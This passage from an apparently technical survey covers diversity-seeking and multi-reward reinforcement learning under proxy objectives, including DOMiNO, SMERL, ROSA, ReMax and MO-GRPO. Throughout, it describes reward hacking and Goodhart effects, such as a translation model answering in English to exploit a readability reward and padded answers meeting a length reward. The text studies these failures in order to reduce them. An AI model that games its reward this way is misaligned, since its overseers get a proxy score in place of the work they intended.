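| Changes after training | Obstacle, force on a joint, failed motors | Altered body and dynamics, failed motors |
| Trials used to choose | 1 per policy, 5 in all | 10 per policy, 100 in all |
| Compared with a single policy | At least as robust in all nine combinations | About equal under small changes, 1.5 to 2.0 times the reward under larger ones |

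In the DOMiNO tests, the program scored the chosen policy over 40 further episodes, so a lucky trial could not inflate the result. About 30 trials in total were enough to beat the single policy. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, because they all learned the same behaviour. These tests therefore isolate the effect of diversity better than SMERL's, where extra policies helped even without a diversity reward.

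Zahavy and colleagues also tried replacing the constraint with a fixed weighting of the two rewards. As they changed the weight, the set jumped from varied but useless policies to good but identical ones, with little in between. SMERL worked about as well as DOMiNO once they found a good value for its bonus weight $c$. But the best value for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes, so DOMiNO's practical advantage is that it needs less tuning.

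A lower $\alpha$ usually made the DOMiNO sets more diverse, but not in one walking task. The paper suggests that a robot may have fewer stable ways to half-walk than to walk. It also notes that the multiplier tends to bring each policy's reward to the threshold. With $\alpha=0.5$, the search then covers mainly policies that earn half the best reward and may miss varied policies that earn more.

### Keeping an archive of behaviours

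Quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing, used this idea earlier. MAP-Elites, one of its best-known algorithms, divides the possible behaviours into a grid, for example by how much of the time each foot is on the ground. It repeatedly makes small random changes to stored policies, tests the results, and keeps the best policy found in each cell. Policies compete only within their own cell, so a slow hop is kept even when walking is much faster.

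In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues built such an archive in simulation for a six-legged robot and then damaged the real robot's legs. The robot tried a gait that had scored well in the archive, used the result to revise the predicted scores of similar gaits, and repeated this until it found one that worked despite the damage. This takes many fewer trials than testing every stored gait, because each failure also lowers the predicted scores of similar gaits.

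The designer still has to choose what the grid measures. DOMiNO also requires a choice of features, although Zahavy and colleagues showed that features learned by the agent's own network can work too. When diversity was measured on the robot's joints, sets trained on learned features scored 1.01, compared with 1.21 for sets trained on the joints themselves. The robot was simple and its measurements were already useful, and Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that raw camera images would be harder.

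### When diversity training finds only one strategy

In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) tested DOMiNO on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, push a cube, flip a cube or steer a rod through a maze. The policies performed the tasks well but mostly in the same way. All five policies often pressed the button with the same part of the arm. In the maze, most of the ten policies took the safe routes around the obstacles.

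The diversity reward helps little here because the arm has to behave badly before it reaches another good behaviour. A walker can gradually shift its weight from one leg to the other and keep walking, but an arm that changes gradually from pressing with its hand to pressing with its elbow misses the button or hits the box along the way. Its task reward then falls below the threshold, and the constraint pulls it back to using its hand.

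The part of the arm differed between training runs but not within a run. A designer who had trained DOMiNO several times might therefore have got more variety from the restarts than from the diversity reward. In the dog experiment, by contrast, restarts gave the same stance each time. The difference suggests that every comparison should include restarts, which are easy to run.

Braun and colleagues' remedy has two stages, the first of which searches over complete movements instead of policies. Each movement is described by a smooth curve that fixes the arm's whole motion in advance. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts a few control points on this curve to find curves that are successful and different from each other. Changing a control point moves the arm along an entirely different path, so the search can jump from one strategy to another without trying the bad movements in between.

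A fixed movement can't respond if the cube slips, so the second stage trains policies that react to what happens. It uses the DOMiNO rewards, but half of each batch of training data comes from the best quarter of the stored movements. Without the diversity reward, the policies became alike again, even when trained on the stored movements.

Across four tasks, with five training runs each, the two-stage method produced sets with 1.5 times the diversity score of the strongest alternative and similar task reward. All methods used the same total number of simulation steps. The diversity score is based on squared distances, so a score 1.5 times as high corresponds to only about 22% more distance between neighbours. The number of distinct strategies would be more informative, and in the maze, at least, the two-stage method found more distinct paths than any other method.

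The features also matter more for an arm than for a walker. Braun and colleagues tried a method that trains policies to be distinguishable without any task reward, then trains them on the task. In the cube task, the arm hardly moved the cube. It learned to wave about in empty space in different ways, which was enough for the discriminator to tell the policies apart.

### A changed robot is not a changed goal

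Almost all these tests change the robot or its surroundings but keep the reward the same. They show that a set of policies can protect against a failed motor, but testing whether it can also protect against a wrong objective requires a different experiment.

SMERL and DOMiNO both choose a policy by running every policy in the changed environment and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is the same kind of reward they trained on. If that reward were a bad proxy for the intended task, more trials would only more reliably identify the policy that scores best on the proxy. Hedging against a wrong objective requires a separate selection signal, such as cross-play in the lever game. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of risks that SMERL's robustness depends on how well the reward matches the intended task.

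Braun and colleagues trained on a badly chosen reward, greatly increasing the penalty for collisions in the button task. Engineers often make this mistake when they want a robot to be safe. The DOMiNO policies learned to stay away from the box altogether and earned almost nothing. The two-stage method had already found ways to press the button, and all its policies still pressed it.

That result is useful to anyone setting such penalties, but it concerns a reward that makes the good policy hard to find. Pressing the button still earned more than avoiding it, so a better search was enough to find the good policy. In the harder case, the wrong behaviour earns more reward, and a better search finds that behaviour sooner.

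Zahavy and colleagues' 2021 paper comes closest to a test with a withheld reward. In one experiment, the walker trained without a task reward and learned to crawl, kneel backwards and do flick-flacks. The researchers then scored each policy on standing, which had played no part in training. The scores measure how well undirected variety happens to cover a new task, but the experiment had no proxy reward, so it can't show what happens when a misleading proxy shapes the set.

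A direct test would be to train a set of policies on one reward, such as speed, and choose from it using another reward withheld from training, such as low load on the left leg. Researchers could compare the chosen policy with one trained on speed alone and with the best of several restarts, using the same amount of computation and number of trials for each. They could then gradually increase the conflict between the two rewards to find when the set stops helping. If the withheld reward is a weighted sum of the features, they could score existing sets from their stored successor features without running the robots again.

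### When the threshold excludes the wanted policy

The near-optimality constraint relies on the proxy to decide which policies are good enough to keep. How much error it tolerates follows from a short calculation that does not come from these papers. Let $P(\pi)$ be a policy's return under the proxy and $T(\pi)$ its true return, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If $\pi_P$ is the best policy under the proxy and $\pi_T$ the best under the true reward, then

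$$P(\pi_T)\ge T(\pi_T)-\delta\ge T(\pi_P)-\delta\ge P(\pi_P)-2\delta.$$

The wanted policy's proxy return is therefore at most $2\delta$ below the best proxy return. If the best proxy return is 1 and the error is at most 0.05, $\alpha=0.9$ always admits the wanted policy. With an error bound of 0.3, the designer would have to lower $\alpha$ to 0.4 to guarantee this. With an error bound of 0.5 or more, no positive threshold is guaranteed to admit it.

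In two earlier examples, the wanted solution would fail the constraint at $\alpha = 0.9$. The lever that works with strangers gets only 0.6 of the best self-play payoff. In Colored MNIST, a digit-only network gets 75% in training and a colour-only one 85%, a ratio of 0.88. Searching longer or adding more policies would not help in either case, because the constraint would still exclude the wanted solution. In CoinRun, the wanted policy would pass at any $\alpha$, because the two goals give equal reward in training.

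The ratio also depends on which score counts as zero. If the designer measures accuracy on Colored MNIST from the 50% that guessing achieves, the same two networks score 25 and 35, and the ratio drops to 0.71. Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change whether a policy meets the threshold, without changing what the best policy does. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that DOMiNO's rule assumes a positive average reward. If the best return is −72, 90% of it is about −65, which no policy can reach.

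The problem is even worse when the proxy can be exploited. In DOMiNO, the first policy sets the threshold and is trained only on the proxy. Suppose policies can earn at most 100 without an exploit, and the first policy finds an exploit that earns 200. At $\alpha=0.9$ the threshold rises to 180, and the constraint pushes every other policy towards the exploit too. The diversity reward then spreads the set over different ways of exploiting the same flaw. The two-stage method bases its threshold on the highest return that any policy has achieved so far, so an exploit found by any policy in the set would have the same effect.

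Kumar and colleagues found the same limit for changed environments. Their theory covers only changes after which the best policy is one that was already close to optimal in training. When they pushed the walking robot harder, the policy that would have worked best was further from optimal in training, so SMERL performed worse.

The cheetah's best policy in training had a return of −72.3, so a 10% margin would end at about −79.5. Under the four strongest pushes, the policies that did best had training returns of −86.3, −87.2 and −133.1, all outside that margin. They were in the set only because SMERL keeps policies that miss the threshold and just stops rewarding them for diversity. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run with noisy scores (the policy at −133.1 did better under a light push than under none). Still, it suggests reporting how the rejected policies perform,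 which would take only a few extra trials.

A designer who suspects the proxy is badly wrong could lower $\alpha$ in stages and inspect the policies that newly qualify at each stage, or keep an archive in which policies compete only with others that behave similarly. Both approaches produce many more candidates, most of them poor. If rewards are positive, setting $\alpha=0$ removes the constraint, so the proxy no longer helps distinguish a useful gait from a robot lying on its back.

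## Training one policy on many possible rewards

A near-optimality threshold relies on a single proxy, but a designer who can name several rewards that might be right can train on all of them. The prudent agent in CoinRun did this by averaging its two candidate rewards. However, the best policy for an average may pursue only one goal, which leaves the designer nothing to choose from. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that varied behaviour is the rational response to not knowing the reward. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), trains a single policy whose answers vary from sample to sample, rather than a separate policy for each behaviour.

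ROSA applies to decisions made in one step. For a language model, the prompt $X$ is the situation and the whole response $Y$ is one action.

### Scoring the best of several answers

The main version, ROSA+Max, draws a reward function $R$ from a distribution $\rho$, draws $n$ answers from the policy, and counts only the best of them under that reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n}R(X,Y_i)\Big].$$

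As an illustration, suppose there are two candidate rewards, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The likelier one pays 1 for action A and nothing for B, and the other pays 1 for B and nothing for A. If the policy takes A with probability $p$, then $n$ draws all miss A with probability $(1-p)^n$ and all miss B with probability $p^n$, so

$$J(p)=0.7\big(1-(1-p)^n\big)+0.3\big(1-p^n\big).$$

With one draw this is $0.3+0.4p$, which is highest when the policy always takes A. With two or more, setting the derivative to zero gives

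$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

| Draws in training | Best probability of A | Average score of the best draw | Average score of a single draw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The policy becomes more even as $n$ grows, because another copy of A adds little when the other draws probably include one already.

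This requires both parts of the objective. Averaging the rewards without taking the best of several draws gives the first row of the table. Taking the best of $n$ under one reward, such as the one that favours A, gives $1-(1-p)^n$, which is again highest at $p=1$. Averaging the two rewards before taking the best of $n$ doesn't help either, because the averaged reward still ranks A above B in every set. If one reward accepts several answers, a mixed policy can score as well as the best deterministic one, but no better.

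The last column shows the loss in expected reward. According to the paper's abstract, ROSA produces diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". That holds when the candidate rewards are equally likely and each is earned by a different answer. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, however, a user who takes only one answer from the policy trained with $n=2$ gets an average reward of 0.58 instead of 0.70.

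### Credit for the answer that no other draw replaces

To train the policy, GX-Chen and colleagues ask how much worse each set of draws would be without one of its answers. For answer $i$ and candidate reward $k$, this difference is

$$A_i^{(k)}=\max_jR_k(X,Y_j)-\max_{j\ne i}R_k(X,Y_j),$$

and the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g=\sum_i\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA_i^{(k)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y_i\mid X),$$

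where $\alpha_k$ is the probability of reward $k$. The estimate is right on average. If there are too many candidate rewards to list, the program can draw a sample of them instead.

In the example with two draws, a pair of As gets no credit because removing either one leaves the best score unchanged. A draw of A gets credit only when the other draw is B. At $p=0.7$ that happens 30% of the time, and multiplying by the reward's weight of 0.7 gives 0.21. A draw of B gets credit when the other draw is A, which happens 70% of the time, and multiplying by its reward's weight of 0.3 also gives 0.21. The two updates balance, so the policy stays at $p=0.7$.

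The same rule can slow learning once the policy is fairly good. If a model answers a maths problem correctly half the time and draws eight answers, exactly one is right in only about 3% of sets, and no answer earns credit in the rest. A variant called ROSA+Softmax replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours high scores, so a second correct answer still raises the set's score. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when the possible rewards are equally likely and each has one correct answer, an even mixture of those answers is optimal for any set score that rises with each correct answer, but by less each time.

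The number of draws also affects how quickly training approaches the best mixture. With $m$ equally likely rewards, the curvature of the objective at its peak is proportional to $n(n-1)(1-1/m)^{n-2}$. For two rewards, this expression equals 2 at $n=2$ and 3 at $n=3$ or 4. It falls to 0.35 at $n=10$, where the peak is so flat that the gradient gives little guidance. The paper suggests using fewer than $2m$ draws.

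### When an unlikely reward gets no answers

With unequal weights, a small $n$ can remove a candidate altogether. Order the rewards from most to least probable. Give each one the number $c_i=\alpha_i^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is larger for less probable rewards. If the best policy serves the first $k$ rewards, the share of its draws that go to the preferred action of reward $i$ is

$$p_i=1-(k-1)\,\frac{c_i}{c_1+\dots+c_k}.$$

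Here $k$ is as large as it can be while $p_k$ stays positive. All the less probable rewards get nothing.

Suppose a designer gives three candidate rewards weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $n=2$, the formula gives the corresponding actions probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%. The third action also gets 0% with $n=3$, but with $n=5$ the probabilities are 47%, 37% and 17%. If the true reward is the one the designer gave a 10% chance, a policy trained with two or three draws would therefore never take the third action, however many answers the designer later sampled from it.

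### Comparison with other ways to get variety

Researchers more often encourage varied answers by adding a bonus to a single reward, such as an entropy bonus, which is larger when the policy is more random. Suppose answers A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth nothing. With a bonus weight of 1, the best policy gives C 16% of the time. Lowering the weight to 0.05 practically eliminates C, but if B is worth 0.9, the policy gives B only 12% of the time. The designer has to find a weight that makes bad answers rare without doing the same to answers only slightly worse than the best.

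A diversity bonus rewards answers that differ from the rest of the set. One common form multiplies each answer's reward by the share of other draws that differ from it. In the same example, a policy that splits its draws evenly between A and C scores 0.25, while one that gives A 99% of the time and C otherwise scores about 0.01. The even mixture of A and B still scores highest, but before reaching it, training can favour a policy that is wrong half the time over one that is almost always right. Eight correct but identical draws score zero in total under this rule.

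GX-Chen and colleagues also compare ROSA with scalarised objectives from multi-objective reinforcement learning. If the objective combines the rewards for each answer and then averages over answers, a deterministic policy is always among the best. If it averages each reward over answers first and then applies a nonlinear function to the averages, a policy that mixes answers can do better than any deterministic one, but ordinary sampling gives a biased estimate of the gradient.

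The paper's comparison table separates ROSA clearly from scalarised objectives, but the two overlap when rewards are 0 or 1. If the policy's average score on reward $k$ is $p_k$, the best of $n$ draws scores $1-(1-p_k)^n$ on average, which is a nonlinear function of $p_k$. ROSA+Max is therefore a scalarised objective in the cases the paper's theorems cover, and its practical advantage is that it can be estimated without bias from $n$ draws. ROSA also needs more information than an entropy bonus, because the designer has to supply the distribution of rewards.

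### Tests with conflicting rewards

The simplest test used a small transformer that reads three integers and writes five. One reward is +1 if all five have the same parity as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The other reward is its negative. Their average is always zero, so the transformer learned nothing from ordinary policy-gradient training, with or without a multiplicative diversity bonus. With both versions of ROSA, it learned to produce all-matching and all-opposite answers about equally often. The test shows how averaging can cancel the training signal, although real candidate rewards rarely cancel exactly.

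Another test had six rewards, each with its own best value of $y$ for every input $x$, and weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A policy trained on the average reward with a small entropy bonus settled on the most heavily weighted rewards. With a large bonus, it covered more of them but also produced many values that no reward favoured. ROSA+Max covered all six peaks, in proportion to their weights according to the paper. For eight draws and six separate peaks, the formula gives shares of about 25%, 20% and 12% for the three weights, so the policy's outputs should be spread slightly more evenly than the weights.

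### Short and long answers to maths problems

In the language-model experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. Each of four equally likely rewards gave 1 for a correct answer in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or more than 4,000.

They then tested it on 500 other problems and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The ROSA policies produced correct answers in all four length ranges, with the same overall pass@k as ordinary training.

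The paper suggests that longer answers can be more detailed and better for teaching, but its one example of a long answer casts doubt on that. Asked to simplify $(1+2i)6-3i$, the model reached $6+9i$ in a few lines, then repeated the calculation several times and added general remarks about complex numbers. The answer came to 4,245 characters, just above the threshold for the longest range. It satisfies the reward for length but would be a poor explanation for a student, so a diverse set of rewards can include bad proxies.

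### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The test closest to the problem of a wrong objective paired each MATH problem with eight simulated judges. Each judge gave a reward of 1 when an answer matched that judge's target. Six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct target, depending on the run, and the program had no information about which ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with training on the average score and on two pessimistic scores that Coste and colleagues suggested for unreliable reward models. One is the lowest of the eight scores, and the other is their mean minus their standard deviation. ROSA held up better than all three as the number of wrong judges grew. A policy trained on the noisy judges also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. The paper presents these results in graphs, without a table of scores.

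A short calculation shows that the pessimistic scores had little chance here. These are the rewards they give a correct answer:

| Correct judges | Lowest score | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0 | −0.21 |

An answer that matches no judge gets 0 in every case. The lowest score therefore never rewards a correct answer if even one judge is wrong. With three or fewer correct judges, the other score ranks an answer that matches no judge above the correct one. Pessimistic scoring suits judges who usually agree, so beating it in this test is weak evidence for ROSA.

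The comparison with the average score is fairer, but ROSA's theory doesn't explain the result. Suppose six judges are right and the other two have different wrong targets. A policy that always gives the correct answer gets the highest average score. With eight draws, the ROSA+Max optimum gives the correct answer only 44% of the time and splits the rest between the two wrong targets. If the trained model did better than that, it probably never reached the optimum, perhaps because it rarely produced the wrong targets and so got no reward for them. In that case, the benefit came from how training progressed and might shrink with longer training or more plausible wrong targets.

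GX-Chen and colleagues name over-optimisation of an imperfect reward model as one of their motivations, but this experiment tests it only indirectly. The judges' errors were fixed in advance, whereas a learned reward model has unknown flaws that training can exploit. A direct test would train against several learned reward models and track the true reward as the proxy rewards rise. At least one judge was always correct, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when every judge is wrong.

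### ReMax and other work on the best of several tries

The same objective had appeared earlier as a method of exploration. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues call it ReMax in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) and trace it to their 2022 preprint. They reason that an agent benefits from trying an uncertain action only if it will get another chance. In a single-step problem with uncertain rewards, ReMax and ROSA+Max are identical.

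For problems with many steps, Nishimori and colleagues apply the maximum to the predicted returns of the actions available in each state. Rather than specify a distribution of rewards, they treat the value function's changing predictions during training as if they were draws from one. Their algorithm, RePPO, allows a fractional number of draws. On four simplified Atari games, it did best with 1.2 to 1.4 draws. More draws kept the policy random for longer but lowered its scores. On Craftax, a larger survival game, RePPO with 1.2 draws earned 11.87% of the maximum reward without any exploration bonus. The best standard agent with an entropy bonus earned 11.85%, and standard agents without one earned 9.31%.

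These results show that the objective can help agents explore over many steps, but they don't test whether it can hedge between goals. In the Atari tests, the trained agents always took their most probable action, which discards any remaining variety. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) analyzes training with one fixed reward and finds that the policy first becomes more random, then converges to a single best action. A policy can keep a mixture of actions after training only if uncertainty about the reward remains.

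In *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits*, Tong, Komiyama and colleagues (2026) study ReMax in a setting where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and updates its beliefs about their rewards. They prove that, for two or more draws, the objective is concave in the action probabilities, so training on a single decision can't get stuck at an inferior local peak. Training a neural network still can, because the network's parameters affect the probabilities in complicated ways. With two draws and no ties between the options' true average rewards, the method is asymptotically optimal. But if early bad luck makes the best option look poor, the agent may go a long time without trying it. A designer who gives the true reward too little weight faces a similar problem, except that no new evidence arrives during training to correct the weight.

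*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method developed at about the same time. A language model writes three answers in one response. The training program scores each answer on several criteria, draws random weights for the criteria, and rewards the whole response for its best answer under those weights. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this objective is a special case of ROSA+Max.

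The experiments compare the full method with random weights alone and with training for the best of $k$ answers alone. On four tasks, including maze navigation and multi-step question answering, the full method matched or beat the strongest methods that train on one fixed score, and its lead grew with the number of answers sampled. But Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues selected the best answer using a weighting they knew in advance, the same one they used to train the standard model. Variety therefore improved the search for a high score on a known objective. The experiments didn't test whether variety helps when that objective is wrong.

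*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gave each type of appearance that the images should include its own reward, and weighted the rewards equally. Compared with the untrained model, the method raised a fairness score by 0.22 to 0.36 on one image generator and by 0.07 to 0.19 on another while maintaining image quality. The method suits this objective well because the designer wants all the listed types and doesn't have to find out which one is right. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the ROSA experiments.

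### What the designer has to supply

ROSA can hedge only between the rewards it is given. If every candidate reward for the boat race gave points for entering arrow tiles, a policy trained on all of them could still circle one tile. The candidates also need to be wrong in different ways. Eight reward models trained on similar data may all overrate long answers, in which case they offer little more protection than one. Ridge Rider needs only one reward, so a designer can use it without guessing how that reward might be wrong. However, its solutions are not guaranteed to differ in the right way.

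Someone also has to choose among the answers. Suppose the user wants B in the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. To have a 95% chance of seeing B, the user needs nine answers from the policy trained on two draws, or six from the policy trained on five. A program can check that many answers to a maths problem, but a person may not want to read nine essays, and a robot may get only one attempt.

If nobody can choose among the answers, a compromise is often better. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. A scores 1 under the first, B scores 1 under the second, and C scores 0.6 under both. A policy trained on the average reward always picks C and scores 0.6. With two draws, ROSA+Max picks A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time. The better of its two answers then scores 0.76 on average, but a single answer scores 0.52. The paper's theorems on the best mixture don't cover this case,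 because they assume that exactly one action satisfies each reward and that no action satisfies two.

A language model that samples a whole response can commit to one approach throughout, but in a task with many steps, an agent that mixes two goals at every step might move towards the coin, then towards the wall, and reach neither. To avoid this, the agent could draw a goal at the start of each episode and give it to the policy as an extra input, much as SMERL does with its policy number. The ROSA experiments did not include such an agent.

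## Combining several rewards in one policy

ROSA's policies give different answers for different rewards, but a policy can also try to satisfy all its rewards at once. This is the most direct way to balance goals. It is also the natural benchmark for a diverse search, because a designer who can train one good compromise doesn't need to collect many policies and choose among them.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

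One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so improving one of them on one reward always costs something on another. In this illustration, all three policies are on the front:

| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
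| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If a designer gives the first reward a weight of $w$ and the second $1-w$, maximising the weighted sum will never produce C. A scores $1+9w$ and B scores $10-9w$, so for any $w$ at least one of them scores 5.5 or more, while C always scores 5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit geometrically. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum pushes the line outwards to the last achievable result it touches. The line can touch the front where it bulges outwards but not where it dents inwards.

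The dent disappears if the policy may randomise. An agent that flips a coin to choose between A and B averages 5.5 on both rewards, which beats C. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the general fact that in a finite environment the achievable averages form a convex shape, which has no dents. So weighted sums miss trade-offs mainly when a policy can't randomise or when every episode has to be balanced, since the coin-flipping agent does badly on one of the two rewards in each episode.

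Hypervolume measures the quality of a whole set of policies. With two rewards, each policy covers the rectangle between a reference point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered. From a reference point of (0, 0), A and B together cover 19, and adding C, which no weighted sum selects, raises this to 35. The policies' relative contributions depend on the reference point. In the full set, 5 of the area is covered only by A and 16 only by C, but moving the reference point to (−10, −10) raises A's share to 55 and leaves C's at 16.

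In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose hypervolume as one of eight benchmark measures. Hypervolume is calculated only from the rewards the designer listed, so it can't be used to detect that the list is wrong. Kong, Yang and colleagues also describe methods that train many policies along the Pareto front and let the user pick one afterwards, much as Ridge Rider finds many solutions before one is chosen. They consider these methods too inefficient for large language models.

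### A rule that penalises losses

A non-linear rule can select C. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, transform each reward $x$ before adding them up:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+x)&x>0\\1-e^{-x}&x\le0.\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, each further gain counts for less, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. C scores 3.58, and A and B each score 3.09. A policy that earned 10 on one reward and −3 on the other would score −16.7, even though its rewards add up to 7.

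An earlier method by Vamplew and colleagues sets a threshold on the safety objective. The new rule learned faster than this method on three of four small tasks and performed equally well after learning.

This caution is useful only if the rewards are right. A faulty reward of −5 contributes −147 to the total, while a reward of 1,000 on another goal adds only 6.9, so one wrong reward can cause a good policy to be rejected.

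### Why optimising a proxy eventually hurts

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is then a simple product,

$$J_R(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R,$$

so each reward points in a fixed direction through the space of policies. That space is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

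As an illustration, suppose the policies fill a triangle with corners (0, 3), (2, −1) and (−1, −1). The proxy reward is $x+y$ and the true reward is $x$, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. Training starts at (0, 0) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Training reaches an edge, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
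| Best under the proxy, (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Best under the true reward, (2, −1) | 1 | 2 |

At first, the proxy return and the true return both rise. Once training reaches the edge, it can raise the proxy return further only by moving along that edge, which leads away from the true goal. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's own direction, so the risk increases with more optimisation.

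The same geometry tells a designer when to stop. Suppose the angle between the proxy $R_P$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop as soon as the next stretch would gain too little proxy return for the distance it covers:

$$\frac{J_P(\pi_{i+1})-J_P(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R_P\|.$$

This inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in the theorem. In the triangle, the first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second 0.45. With $\theta=45°$ the threshold is 1, so training stops at (1, 1). If the designer wrongly assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37, and training would continue until the true return fell back to zero.

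Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for the worst case over all rewards of the same size within the angle $\theta$. It amounts to maximising

$$J_P(\pi)-\tan(\theta)\,\|R_P\|\,\|\eta_\perp\|,$$

where $\eta_\perp$ is the part of $\eta$ at right angles to the proxy. In the triangle, this also selects (1, 1). It guards against every reward between "maximise $x$" and "maximise $y$", and the cost of this protection is half the true return that was available. A diverse set containing (2, −1) would avoid that cost, but this policy earns only a third of the best proxy return, so a near-optimality threshold of 0.9 would exclude it.

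Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 small experiments in grids, trees and random environments to measure how often the true return falls. They drew pairs of rewards at random, blended them to get proxies at various angles, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of cases. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

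Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The main experiments test only early stopping, not the worst-case objective. Both methods need a reliable bound on the angle, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward may find hard to supply.

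### How normalisation changes the weights

In language-model training, the effective weights on different rewards often differ from the ones the designer chose. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and scores them. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With several rewards, designers usually add them up and then normalise the total.

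Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward that varies most then dominates. For large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. Take two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second supplies $0.01/1.01$ of the total variance, or about 1%, and its correlation with the advantage is only 0.10. If the two rewards also have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the second one's correlation with the advantage is −0.42, so training actively works against it.

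An important reward can still have a small spread. Its designer may have used a scale from 0 to 0.1, or most responses may already satisfy it.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A=\sum_i\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}.$$

If two rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their scales. In the example where the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage.

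Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, rewarding both accuracy and readability. When they trained a small Llama model with GRPO to translate English into Japanese, it learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. The results for Chinese show how common such failures became:

| Training of the Llama model | Not in Chinese | Preferred to the untrained model |
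|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty for other languages | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with the same penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

A language model made the comparisons in the last column, with no human evaluation. Separate normalisation clearly helped, but ordinary GRPO did almost as well once the readability reward was repaired. Normalising both rewards with fixed averages and spreads measured beforehand also prevented the failure on Japanese. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from putting the rewards on sensible scales.

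Giving rewards equal influence also has drawbacks. On a general instruction-following task, one reward favoured longer answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. Training a Qwen model with MO-GRPO changed its scores on the two rewards from 5.55 and 0.42 to 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the right result when rewards conflict, but it also means training achieved very little. Dividing by the spread can also amplify meaningless differences. In a group of two responses, scores of 0.500 and 0.501 have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1.

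### Adjusting priorities during training

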